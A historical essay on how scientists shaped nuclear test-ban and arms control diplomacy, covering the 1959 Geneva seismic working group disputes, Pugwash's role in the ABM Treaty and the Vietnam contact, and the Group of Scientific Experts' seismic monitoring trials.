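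The formulas differed partly because the two sides disagreed about which readings to use. Riznichenko excluded two Californian stations, Woody and Barrett, whose readings for Blanca were much lower than the others. He also excluded every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. These exclusions raised Blanca's average magnitude from 4.8 to 5.1. Romney insisted on using all the data, and the American statistician John Tukey said that almost any other statistician would find the Soviet procedure very peculiar.

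Riznichenko had a physical reason for the second exclusion. A layer deep in the Earth bends seismic waves away from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from their source, so readings in this "shadow zone" tend to be weak. Richards and Zavales regard this as one of the more substantial Soviet criticisms, along with the objection that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The delegations also used different magnitude scales, and seismologists did not yet know exactly how to convert between them. Riznichenko hinted that the Americans had picked the scale that gave them the lowest numbers.

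Later measurements did not clearly support either side. For the Nevada test site, Richards and Zavales cite a 1981 formula, M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which puts a one-kiloton test at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two values of 1959. At the main Soviet test site, the same explosion would register about 4.45, higher than even the Soviet delegation had claimed. Much of the argument was about a universal formula, but none exists because magnitude depends on the local rock and on how well the region transmits seismic waves.

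### The instruments

Another reason the Soviet scientists set the American data aside was that the Hardtack stations had used a seismograph, designed by Hugo Benioff of Caltech, that differed slightly from the one specified in the 1958 report. Fisk called the objection quibbling and said that no existing instrument, Soviet ones included, met the specification.

In the second week, someone noticed that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report did not match. Each delegation had read the specification as describing the instruments it used at home. The only American at the 1958 conference who was fluent in Russian had left before the final texts were ready.

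The Americans then built a seismograph that followed the Soviet reading of the report and on 9 December installed it in Oklahoma next to one like those used for Hardtack. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading was clearly worse at showing first motion. The Soviet scientists still maintained that the Hardtack data did not count, because the instruments were not the ones specified in the report.

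### Decoupling

The Americans also brought a theory of how to hide a test. In an ordinary underground explosion, the blast crushes and permanently deforms the surrounding rock. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves, an effect called *decoupling*. Scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might then look like a one-kiloton explosion.

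The physicists Albert Latter and Hans Bethe presented the theory in Geneva. Latter, who had helped develop it, opposed a test ban and had written a book with Edward Teller, the best-known opponent. Bethe was a prominent supporter of a ban. He had told the 1958 conference that decoupling would not work and now had to admit that his calculations had been wrong. He later wrote that he felt "deeply embarrassed" because the theory implied that the Russians might cheat on a huge scale.

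Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to stop it from ending. One of Fedorov's colleagues argued that a cavity would barely change the signal, and another that it might strengthen it. Barth writes that the Soviet side dismissed decoupling as speculation. According to Jacobson and Stein, and to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet side eventually accepted the theory but saw no proof that anyone could use it in practice.

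This was a fair objection. British experiments with small charges of TNT had supported the theory, as did a series of American chemical explosions that ran into 1960, though the reduction in the American series was less than 300-fold. The difficulty was in making the hole. In 1962 the United States planned a $3.2 million cavity for a test of only 100 tons. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

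Bethe defended a result that damaged his own cause, which is the best evidence that the Americans were not simply arguing for the policy they preferred. But he did so alongside the rest of his delegation, and no Soviet scientist argued against his own cause in the same way.

Technical Working Group 2 broke up on 18 December without a common report on the main questions. The scientists attached four annexes to a short procedural text. One listed improvements to the network that all three delegations accepted, and the other three gave each delegation's views. The British agreed with the Americans on most points, but not on magnitudes or the number of earthquakes. Fedorov attacked the Americans' scientific integrity in front of the diplomats, and several of the American scientists feared that they had lost relationships with Soviet colleagues that had taken years to build.

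### The sealed stations

The diplomats tried to work around the disagreement. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that would register above magnitude 4.75, which it equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold in March, on condition that everyone also refrained from smaller tests. Scientists met again that year to plan joint research, but Soviet diplomats then retracted positions their scientists had taken. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the Geneva conference closed the following January.

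Meanwhile, American research was making detection look easier. Older estimates, based on records from 1932 and 1936, had put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 at about 600 a year. Better data reduced the estimate to 170. When American officials presented the new findings in July 1962, they chose not to propose another working group. According to Jacobson and Stein, the experience of 1959 had left the officials doubting that scientists could stay out of politics in such a group. Instead, they sent scientists to brief the neutral delegations informally.

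That September, three American and three Soviet scientists signed the Pugwash proposal for sealed seismic stations. Riznichenko was a seismologist, but none of the Americans was. The stations, soon known as "black boxes", would record automatically on a country's territory without foreign staff. All six scientists thought an international commission with such records would need "very few on-site inspections".

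The Soviet government took up the proposal in December and named three sites. It also agreed to let foreigners help deliver and replace the equipment, the first time in a year that it had accepted any foreign presence on its soil for this purpose. But it presented the boxes as a substitute for inspections, while the Western governments thought the boxes could only reduce the number of inspections. The British and Americans wanted experts to discuss the details, but the Soviet negotiators, who had been through such talks before, wanted agreement in principle first.

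Khrushchev then wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year, believing the Americans wanted this. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had asked for eight to ten. Part of the confusion may have come from a private conversation in October between Fedorov and Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, who knew each other through Pugwash. Wiesner said that if the Soviet Union accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably lower its own demand. He meant to get the talks moving and did not name three as an acceptable figure. Khrushchev later said that he had persuaded his ministers to make the offer and felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more. This is his own account, passed on by Norman Cousins, but if it is right, the message sent through the informal channel did more harm than good.

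Negotiators exchanged lists of possible sites and measurements of their background noise in January 1963. The Americans thought that seven sealed stations might be enough, while the Soviet side would accept only three. The talks ended on 31 January without agreement on stations or inspections.

### The treaty of 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow with instructions to try once more for a complete ban. His delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press, who asked to meet Soviet colleagues and heard that they were all away or unavailable. The negotiators gave up on a complete ban within days and finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July.

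The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provided for no control posts, inspections or international organisation, so each country would rely on its own means of detection. The five years of argument over the Geneva network contributed nothing to the text. Fallout declined sharply, but testing moved underground, where six countries carried out more than 1,500 tests over the next three decades.

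### Politics, thin data and the order of the talks

The scientists had data from only one explosion in 1958 and a handful in 1959, so a competent seismologist could defend either formula. The British refused to follow the Americans on magnitudes, which suggests that the doubt was real. Barth found nothing in the verbatim records to show that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and no instruction telling the Americans to disagree. But Barth also found that each Soviet and American scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans held very different views about a test ban. Uncertainty alone should have divided each delegation internally as well.

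Later evidence supported the optimists, though nobody could have proved them right at the time. In 1959 Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. Yet the 1958 plan depended on first motion, which turned out to be very unreliable. The method that worked compares two kinds of seismic wave, because earthquakes send much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions of similar size do. Seismologists were only establishing this around 1963. By the late 1960s they could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network.

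Politics is the better explanation for the failure to ban underground tests in 1963. By then the two sides disagreed over whether to allow three inspections or eight, and no seismologist could say which number was right. Soviet leaders feared espionage, and Khrushchev said he could not make a second concession to the West. Richards and Zavales doubt that enough US senators would have voted for a complete ban even if the negotiators had agreed on a number.

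Holding the technical talks before settling policy did the most damage to the expert group. Eisenhower sent scientists to recommend a system before his government had decided what risk it would accept, so a few physicists in Geneva in effect made that decision. The experts had written that each detection method would probably improve, but diplomats treated 170 to 180 posts as the fixed basis for the next three years of negotiation. New evidence then threatened a political bargain, and Fedorov defended the 1958 report as if it were a binding agreement.

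Deciding on the risk first might have prevented negotiations. Eisenhower's advisers were so divided that, as Jacobson and Stein suggest, the United States might never have entered talks without the experts' report.

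## Pugwash, missile defence and the limits of its influence, 1963–1972

The best-known claim that Pugwash changed a government's policy concerns missile defence. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In May 1972 it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the United States, which allowed each country only two sites for such defences. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that American scientists convinced Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous, and that these colleagues helped convince their leaders.

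Much of the case depends on this one book, which Kraft and colleagues call the only in-depth study to place the Soviet Pugwash group in the context of international politics.

### Why a defence can be dangerous

The American argument started from deterrence. Each side refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate, so anything that might block retaliation weakens deterrence.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 150. A country worried about the other's defence can cancel it by building 150 more missiles, probably for less than the defence cost. If both do this, they have more weapons but are no safer.

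The defence also rewards striking first. If one country attacks and destroys 800 of the other's missiles on the ground, 200 are left to retaliate. The attacker's defence stops 150 of these, so only 50 arrive instead of 200. The same defence does much less for a country that waits, because it then faces up to 1,000 missiles at once. In a crisis, each government would know this and know that the other knew it.

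The scientists had some evidence for the first effect. At a meeting in Moscow in 1967, the American George Rathjens told Soviet scientists that his country was developing missiles with several warheads each in response to missile defences, and that it was perhaps overreacting. *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential record of the meeting, includes his remarks.

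The argument holds only if both sides intend to keep nuclear weapons. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, said at the same meeting that defences would be extremely unsettling if each side kept a small deterrent, which he had once put at 100 to 200 missiles. If both sides gave up their missiles, defences might be useful, because they could stop the few that one side had hidden. Soviet diplomats had spent years proposing general disarmament, and Soviet scientists did not at first accept an argument that took deterrence for granted (Evangelista, in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*).

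### From Udaipur to the treaty

Evangelista traces the argument's route to the Soviet government in roughly five steps:

1. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, American scientists made the case against missile defence to sceptical Soviet colleagues.
2. Some of them continued the discussion in a smaller American–Soviet study group.
3. During 1964 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet delegation, became more sympathetic.
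4. He and other Soviet participants had access to senior leaders and used it.
5. The leaders came to accept the argument and sought strict limits on defences in the arms talks that opened in November 1969.

The meetings are well documented. According to Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996), the idea of a bilateral group came up at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The State Department was wary and in the early 1960s forbade members of an official arms control advisory board to pursue such contacts through Pugwash. In 1963 the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty became the group's American chairman and the Ford Foundation agreed to fund it. Its first joint meeting took place off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive guide *RG XXI-B*.

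Kubbig thinks the large conferences could not have done this work alone. The few people who met for two weeks knew one another through Pugwash, but their smaller meeting let them return to an objection several times, and they did not have to agree on a public statement at the end.

### Did Soviet scientists change their minds?

The evidence about Millionshchikov comes mainly from two American scientists who met him before and after the informal meetings of 1964 and thought the discussions had made him more sympathetic. Other accounts of his views differ, and the two Americans were describing their own success. But they knew him well enough to notice a change, and nobody has offered a better explanation for it.

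A later Soviet source supports the general claim but gives a different date. In the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists that, in the late 1960s, American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists about missile defence. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes the letter. Perhaps Millionshchikov changed his mind early and others followed slowly.

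The group's troubles are consistent with a slow change. Contact dwindled after 1964 as the Vietnam War escalated. An American intelligence report, *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), indicates that Millionshchikov had failed to get clearance for an earlier meeting. The two sides met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967, and Doty opened by regretting that they had not been in close contact for three years.

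The Moscow record complicates the story that Americans taught the Russians, because both sides had shifted their positions somewhat. The Soviet side's agenda included ways of reducing missile defences "and keeping them thin", which suggests that its scientists already accepted much of the argument for limiting them. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian, remarked that it was the Americans who had changed. He recalled that at Udaipur they had not discussed offensive and defensive weapons together, as Soviet proposals always had. Wiesner replied that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess what missile defences would do. By 1967 both sides wanted to limit the two kinds of weapon together.

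Soviet scientists could also have learned the argument against missile defences without Pugwash. American journals covered it extensively, and in March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin set out the technical case in *Scientific American*. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet nuclear weapons and did not attend Pugwash, wrote to the party leadership in 1967 to support an agreement to stop building missile defences. But Sakharov was unusually independent. Most of his colleagues were probably easier to persuade in person, by people they had known for years who could explain why limits served both Soviet and American interests.

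### Did the leaders hear them?

Soviet participants had access. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies people from the defence ministry, the military-industrial apparatus and the KGB among those present. Several Soviet observers sat at the back and said nothing throughout. The scientist Aleksandr Shchukin, who took an active part, later joined the Soviet delegation to the arms talks. Henry Kissinger, one of the seven American participants, became President Nixon's national security adviser 13 months later.

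There is much less evidence of what Soviet scientists told their leaders. Evangelista shows that they had opportunities to speak at important moments, and that leaders took an interest when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, argued for a strategy based on deterrence at a key meeting on offensive weapons. He would have discussed arms control with Millionshchikov, his vice-president, but no document connects his advice to Pugwash.

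Soviet officials eventually used the American argument in public and in private talks. They may have believed it, but they may also have adopted their opponents' vocabulary as a convenient way to signal that they were ready to negotiate.

In a 1972 report to the Academy, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to the ABM Treaty and five other agreements, according to Evangelista's slides for the physics centre ICTP. But Evangelista and colleagues note that he was trying to justify continued government support. He was therefore unlikely to report that the treaties would have happened without Pugwash.

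### Was their advice needed?

This is the weakest part of the argument. Soviet leaders had at least three other reasons to limit missile defences.

Soviet officials could hear the case against large missile defences from American officials. On 16 January 1964, shortly before the Udaipur conference, the head of the US arms control agency, William Foster, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch that both countries could give up such defences. He estimated that a major system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes Dobrynin's recollection of the lunch, and *On Libya Antimissile defense* (Timerbaev, 2023) describes it as apparently the first of several such approaches. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara made the case to the Soviet premier, Aleksei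 Kosygin, who rejected it.

Kosygin's reaction fits neither explanation well. American officials had not convinced him with the argument, but neither had three years of whatever Soviet scientists were telling the government. The two channels are also hard to separate, because Wiesner and several of his colleagues had advised the US government, and officials and scientists often repeated one another's ideas. A Soviet leader might have trusted the argument more after hearing it from both, or from a Soviet scientist who had nothing to gain by helping Washington.

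By the time of the talks, Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an agreement because they hoped it would improve relations with the United States. During Johnson's last two years in office, according to a U.S. State Department history, they had delayed talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. But wanting an agreement does not explain why they chose strict limits on missile defence in particular, especially if they still had hopes for the technology.

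Those hopes may have been fading. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, a member of the US National Security Council staff, judged that a very small number of missiles carrying decoys could probably overwhelm Moscow's defences. It later emerged that the system could deal with only six or seven incoming missiles, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). If Soviet leaders knew this, they gave up little by signing the treaty. But it is unclear how pessimistic their own advisers were, and some of the pessimism may have come from scientists. According to the 1980s letter, the Americans had called defences futile as well as dangerous.

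The surviving evidence supports two accounts about equally well. In the first, all the technical advisers had given up on missile defence and leaders traded away something they did not expect to work, so the stability argument made no difference to the decision. In the second, which Evangelista favours, leaders still had some faith in the technology, and scientists' warnings helped persuade them to limit it. Even the second account would not show that the treaty depended on Pugwash, because Soviet leaders might have accepted an American proposal for strict limits during the bargaining, or taken the same advice from someone like Sakharov.

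It is therefore safer to say that Pugwash raised the chances of a policy that leaders already had reasons to favour. That is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than causing the treaty. The evidence does not support Kubbig's claim that the scientists brought about a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position.

The treaty's effects were also mixed. By 1972 neither country was close to building a defence that could stop a full-scale attack, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing quickly afterwards. The companion agreement on offensive missiles, which Pugwash probably influenced little, may have mattered more to the arms race. The National Security Archive reports that Nixon's officials valued the ABM Treaty because it could check the Soviet strategic threat, a more traditional motive than the scientists' worries about stability. Still, the two agreements were the superpowers'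 first to limit their strategic weapons, and they made later negotiations easier.

Pugwash was among the largest and longest-running dialogues between rival powers, which is a better reason to choose it than its fame. A case chosen because it is a famous success can show how a dialogue might affect policy and how large the effect could be, but not how often dialogues succeed. Pugwash's Soviet participants also had unusually good connections, so its results may not carry over to groups whose members cannot reach a minister.

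### PENNSYLVANIA, the Vietnam contact

In 1967 Pugwash contacts also carried messages between the American and North Vietnamese governments during the Vietnam War. In June, Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and State Department consultant, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris where participants discussed approaching Hanoi. Two Frenchmen agreed to go: Herbert Marcovitch, a biologist active in Pugwash, and Raymond Aubrac, a former Resistance leader who had put up North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, at his house in 1946.

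They met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong, in Hanoi in July. Dong told them that talks could begin if the United States stopped bombing the North, even if it did not announce the halt. Kissinger passed this to Washington, where officials code-named the contact PENNSYLVANIA.

In August the Johnson administration replied with an offer to stop the bombing on the understanding that productive talks would follow promptly. It would assume that Hanoi would not take advantage of the pause. American aircraft then bombed Hanoi heavily as the two envoys were preparing to return, and North Vietnam refused them visas. Messages went through Mai Van Bo, Hanoi's representative in Paris, who refused to meet Kissinger in person. Hanoi objected to any conditions, and Bo ended the exchange in October.

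By then President Johnson had made similar terms public in a speech in San Antonio, Texas. At the Moscow meeting that December, Kissinger spent much of the second day explaining the American position. He complained that Hanoi always said talks "could" rather than "would" follow a bombing halt. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, replied that Russian did not make this distinction.

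PENNSYLVANIA got further than most unofficial contacts because real offers reached people who could accept them. It failed because the two governments' terms were too far apart and because the officials running the air war did not adjust it to suit the diplomacy. Formal talks opened in Paris in May 1968, after Johnson had cut back the bombing.

The war also threatened the discussions on missile defence. Millionshchikov told the Americans in Moscow that he personally could not imagine an arms agreement while the United States stayed on a course that might lead to a military confrontation. But Nixon later signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow while American aircraft were still bombing North Vietnam.

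### Trouble in Washington and the invasion of Czechoslovakia

While the study group was trying to influence Moscow, American Pugwash was losing support at home. A press release from a September 1964 conference at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, mentioned that one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, called the conference a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies. Bernard Feld, a physicist who ran the American group, replied that an occasional small propaganda victory was worth accepting in exchange for access to some of Eastern Europe's most influential scientists.

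In Kraft and Sachse's collection, the historian Paul Rubinson shows how this suspicion affected the group. Johnson stopped sending the conferences a presidential greeting. At Venice in 1965, Feld took a more "establishment" line than usual because he thought Washington was treating the conference as a test. Thompson complained again anyway. The State Department briefed American participants discreetly but sent no official representative, which made it easier to disown the results.

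The study group avoided much of this trouble. It issued no public statements, and its American members consulted officials beforehand. On 5 December 1967 they met State Department and arms control staff. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), most people there thought the best result in Moscow would be getting the Soviet government into official talks. Wiesner then told the Soviet scientists that his government was willing, and suggested that both groups urge their governments to begin.

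The Soviet government agreed to talks in mid-1968. In August, on the eve of the announcement of formal talks and a summit, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion wrecked the summit plans, and negotiations did not start until late 1969.

Pugwash went ahead with its next conference, which opened in Nice three weeks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Participants could not avoid discussing the superpowers' military interventions there and in Vietnam. In a paper from that year, Doty argued that both interventions were undermining efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and he advised, "End the Vietnam War. Get out of Czechoslovakia." The conference's statement called complete American withdrawal from Vietnam a necessary condition for peace. Soviet participants could support this openly, whereas criticising the invasion would have put them at odds with the government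 that let them travel.

In 1969 Pugwash held its annual conference in Sochi, in the Soviet Union, a year after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. Continuing to meet was easier because participants attended in a personal capacity, and none of them had ordered the invasion or could speak for those who had. But meeting as usual with citizens of the occupying country disappointed scientists who had hoped that Pugwash would take moral positions.

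### Members who thought Pugwash too close to governments

Kraft's *From Dissent to Diplomacy* describes a crisis inside Pugwash by 1967, as members' interests clashed over Vietnam and European security. American officials were calling the conferences a propaganda platform for Moscow, while some founders and early supporters had the opposite complaint.

Bertrand Russell had turned to civil disobedience and campaigning against the Vietnam War, and Eugene Rabinowitch thought Pugwash had become "much too tame" for him. Cyrus Eaton wrote in 1966 that aggressively anti-communist scientists, some of them connected with the CIA, were gaining influence at every conference. The American chemist Linus Pauling claimed that the CIA had given Pugwash $100,000 in 1961. He had no evidence, but the accusation became more damaging in February 1967, when newspapers revealed that the agency had secretly financed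 many academic and cultural organisations.

Feld checked and assured his colleagues that Pugwash had taken no covert money. He joked that the CIA must have thought them too unreliable or ineffective to fund. Rabinowitch was less certain about a $3,500 grant from the Kaplan Fund, a foundation that had passed on CIA money. Rubinson finds that American members worried much more about looking like the CIA's puppets than Moscow's.

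Open funding could also push the group towards officials. In 1960 representatives of the Ford Foundation apparently told the American committee that it would need more "reliable" leaders, such as Doty, to get Ford's money. The committee kept Rabinowitch, and Ford paid for the 1961 conferences anyway. But two years later Ford was supporting a study group led by Doty.

Japanese scientists raised a more fundamental objection. The historian Akira Kurosaki has studied their dissent, and John Krige describes his findings in the review forum by Evangelista and colleagues. In the 1960s American and Soviet participants increasingly discussed how to make deterrence stable, but the Japanese group, like much of the Japanese public after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. From that point of view, opposing missile defence was objectionable because it meant protecting each side's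 ability to destroy the other's cities.

The physicist Hideki Yukawa, who had signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, was among these critics. He and fellow physicists Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Shoichi Sakata organised a separate scientists' conference in Kyoto in 1962. Yukawa and Tomonaga issued a declaration at a Pugwash symposium there in 1975, calling for the world to move beyond deterrence.

Doty told the Moscow meeting that general and complete disarmament had not been a useful slogan for tackling the arms race that decade. He was probably right that neither government would negotiate seriously on that basis. Accepting deterrence gave the study group a proposal that officials could use, but it meant giving up the goal that had brought many scientists to Pugwash.

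The results did not impress everyone who had made that choice. In October 1967 Garwin, who supported limits on missile defence, wrote that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", though he added that they had educated some very important people. Official arms talks then made Pugwash less necessary. Feld recalled in 1981 that it had seemed less and less interesting as relations improved in the 1970s, because governments had many other channels. The American Academy ended its part in Doty's study group in 1975, some years before the two countries' national academies set up their own arms control committees.

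## Shared measurement and the science academies, from 1976

In 1958, experts meeting in Geneva had less than eight weeks to agree on a way to detect nuclear tests, and diplomats then bargained over the experts' numbers. In 1976, another official expert group began work in Geneva on almost the same problem. It had far more time and was under less pressure because no complete test ban was in sight. The group met for 20 years, and today's network for detecting nuclear tests grew out of its design.

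### A permanent group with a narrow task

Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, had the idea for the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). In July 1973 they attended a meeting of seismologists at the Geneva disarmament conference, a standing forum of governments that later became the Conference on Disarmament. Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who was also at the meeting and later joined the group, writes in *The GSE Story* that they realised such occasional meetings would not lead to anything concrete. They wanted a group that would meet regularly and have a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed it, and the conference created it on 22 July 1976.

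Governments asked the group to specify a monitoring system made up of a worldwide network of seismic stations, links to send their data promptly, and centres to analyse it. The members did not have to draft a treaty or decide how large a secret test a government could tolerate missing. The latter decision had caused trouble for the experts of 1958.

The United States attended the first session that August. Soviet experts were absent but had joined by the following summer. Ulf Ericsson of neutral Sweden chaired the group until he died in November 1982, and the members unanimously elected Dahlman to replace him. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian seismologist, was scientific secretary throughout. Soviet experts worked with him for two decades, even though Norway belonged to NATO and the United States had paid for his observatory, NORSAR, largely because southern Norway was a good place to record Soviet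 explosions.

The members wrote papers, alone or with colleagues, and Ringdal compiled them into reports. In 1980 the members set up five study groups, each with two leaders. Three of the groups had one leader from each side of the Cold War: Canada and East Germany, West Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Norway and Bulgaria.

Every main report needed unanimous agreement, which could easily have reduced the text to platitudes. In the third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984), the members avoided this by agreeing on the main text and the appendices that contained recommendations or instructions, while other appendices summarised individual countries' research and reflected only those countries' views. A delegation could therefore record a result without persuading everyone else to endorse it.

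### Readings and waveforms

The group's first report, in 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations that would share two kinds of data. *Level I* data were brief readings from each signal, such as its arrival time, strength and main frequency. Stations would send these routinely over the network that weather services used to exchange observations. *Level II* data were mostly waveforms, the full recordings of the ground's movement. These took up much more space, so stations would send them only when a country asked about a particular event.

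A reading is one analyst's interpretation of a recording, so anyone who receives only the reading has to trust the analyst. A scientist in another country who has the waveform can measure the signal again, filter out noise and look for features the first analyst missed. The American and Soviet delegations of 1959 had argued bitterly over which readings to count. Shared waveforms would have let each side check the other's work, though they would not have ended the argument.

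International centres would locate events and send the results to every participant. They would not accuse anyone of cheating, because the system was meant to help each state reach its own judgement. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, note that the eventual treaty kept this division of labour.

### Meeting through the early 1980s

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a complete test ban from 1977 to 1980 without success. Relations then became much worse, but the group went on meeting about twice a year. The Committee on Disarmament (1981), as the conference was then called, received a report on the group's eleventh session in February 1981. American and Soviet experts both attended the fifteenth session, which opened two years later (Committee on Disarmament, 1983). In November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of separate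 talks in Geneva on medium-range missiles. Just over three months later, Soviet experts joined their colleagues in adopting the group's third report, which drew on more than 200 national papers.

Experts exchanged technical work at these meetings, but slowly. In February 1983 some experts discussed a proposal for a new data exchange over the weather network. Others called the discussion premature because the World Meteorological Organization had not yet given its final permission. The organization gave it later that year, and the test of the exchange took place in the autumn of 1984.

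### Three tests

The group ran three worldwide trials of its design:

| Test | Stations | Countries | Data shared | Analysis centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 | 37 | Readings only | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (near Washington) |
| April–June 1991 | 60 | 34 | Readings and waveforms | Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra, Arlington |
| January 1995–early 2000 | 133 by the end | 60 by the end | Continuous waveforms from the main stations, others on request | Arlington |

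The 1984 test showed that the weather network could carry seismic readings in many parts of the world without corrupting them. Most of the group's procedures worked, although equipment and standards needed improvement. Redrafting delayed the full report on the test, which the members adopted by consensus in 1986.

At its March 1986 session, the group could not agree on what to do next. Some delegations wanted its future work to take account of the conference's discussions on a test ban, because they considered the two "organically linked" (Conference on Disarmament, 1986). Others replied that this was outside the group's scientific responsibilities. The demand for a link probably came from the Soviet side. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and was pressing the United States to do the same, so technical studies without negotiations could look like a way to postpone a ban.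 Khrushchev had suspected the same in 1958.

### The Soviet change of July 1986

Ringdal and his co-authors recall that the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps until July 1986. That month the Soviet ambassador, Victor Israelyan, told the conference that digital recording and better communications would allow a much more effective exchange, including waveforms, and the group agreed to hold a large test of waveform exchange. The USSR's *Seismic verification of the non-conducting of nuclear tests* (1986), a two-page paper on sharing waveforms, followed in August. In October a British minister, Baroness Young, told Parliament that the ambassador's statement had removed "an important block" to agreement (Hansard, 1986).

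A change in the Soviet leadership, rather than in technology, explains the timing. In March 1984 the group had already reported national studies showing that modern links could send digital waveforms quickly and in almost any quantity. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, wanted a test ban, and the group's contribution was to have a detailed plan ready.

After years of not attending the group's technical workshops outside Geneva, Soviet experts also began to travel. In May 1987 several visited NORSAR, including Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy. A Norwegian diplomat heard him say "amazing" in Russian during a demonstration of NORSAR's newest array, a set of seismometers whose signals a computer combines to make weak events easier to detect.

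Preparations for the next test made the scientists' methods comparable as well as their data. Under the plan published by the Conference on Disarmament (1988), Canada would distribute an American computer program for detecting signals, and experts from 12 countries, including the Soviet Union, would run it and compare the results with those of their own programs. Australia and the Soviet Union would install Swedish analysis software. Canada would also send the same part of the 1984 data to all four planned centres to see whether they got the same results.

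### What the tests found

The main phase of the 1991 test lasted 42 days. The stations reported about 65,000 signals and sent more than 80,000 waveform segments, and fewer than 2% of messages had formatting errors. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that the analysis went less well. The centres left more than half of the signals unmatched to any event. All four centres found only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins, even though they exchanged their results every day. About half the stations were in or around Europe, so the network picked up many quarry blasts there but much less in Africa and South America.

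The test convinced the group that the final system should have only one centre, although having four was politically attractive because one was in Moscow and another near Washington. Each country could still check the single centre's work, because it would distribute the data as well as its conclusions.

The new centre also needed a better way to match signals to events. Older programs started with a guess at an event's location and searched for signals that fitted it. NORSAR's method, generalized beamforming, instead covers the map with a grid. For each grid point, the computer searches for signals that reached different stations at the times expected from an event there. If enough signals match, it records an event.

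The third test began on 1 January 1995, while governments were negotiating the treaty. A year later 45 countries were sending data from 42 main stations and 85 supporting ones, according to Ringdal's *Monitoring a CTBT* (NORSAR, 1996). Ringdal concluded that one centre could analyse all the data on time. He also reported that recruiting countries had been much harder than expected, and that many conclusions came only from regions with good coverage. The network still needed a lot of calibration before it could locate events on every continent to within 1,000 square kilometres, roughly the area an inspection team could search.

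The United States paid for the centre, which employed about 50 people and cost an estimated $30 million a year. This funding gave one nuclear power a great deal of control over a system that was meant to be shared. Scientists from other countries worked there, which presumably offset some of that control, and in 2000 the United States gave the software to the treaty's new organisation in Vienna.

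### Settling an argument about cheating

Joint measurement also helped with a dispute outside the group. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed not to conduct underground tests of weapons larger than 150 kilotons. Some Americans later accused the Soviet Union of breaking this limit, because several explosions in Kazakhstan had produced very strong signals.

But a bomb exploded at the Soviet site gives a stronger signal than one of the same size in Nevada. In 1986 the American seismologist Otto Nuttli suggested estimating the size from a different wave, called Lg, which travels through the Earth's crust. NORSAR scientists, about 4,000 kilometres from the Soviet site, compared the two waves and found that the one normally used gave unusually high estimates for tests in the southern part of the site, where the suspicious explosions had taken place.

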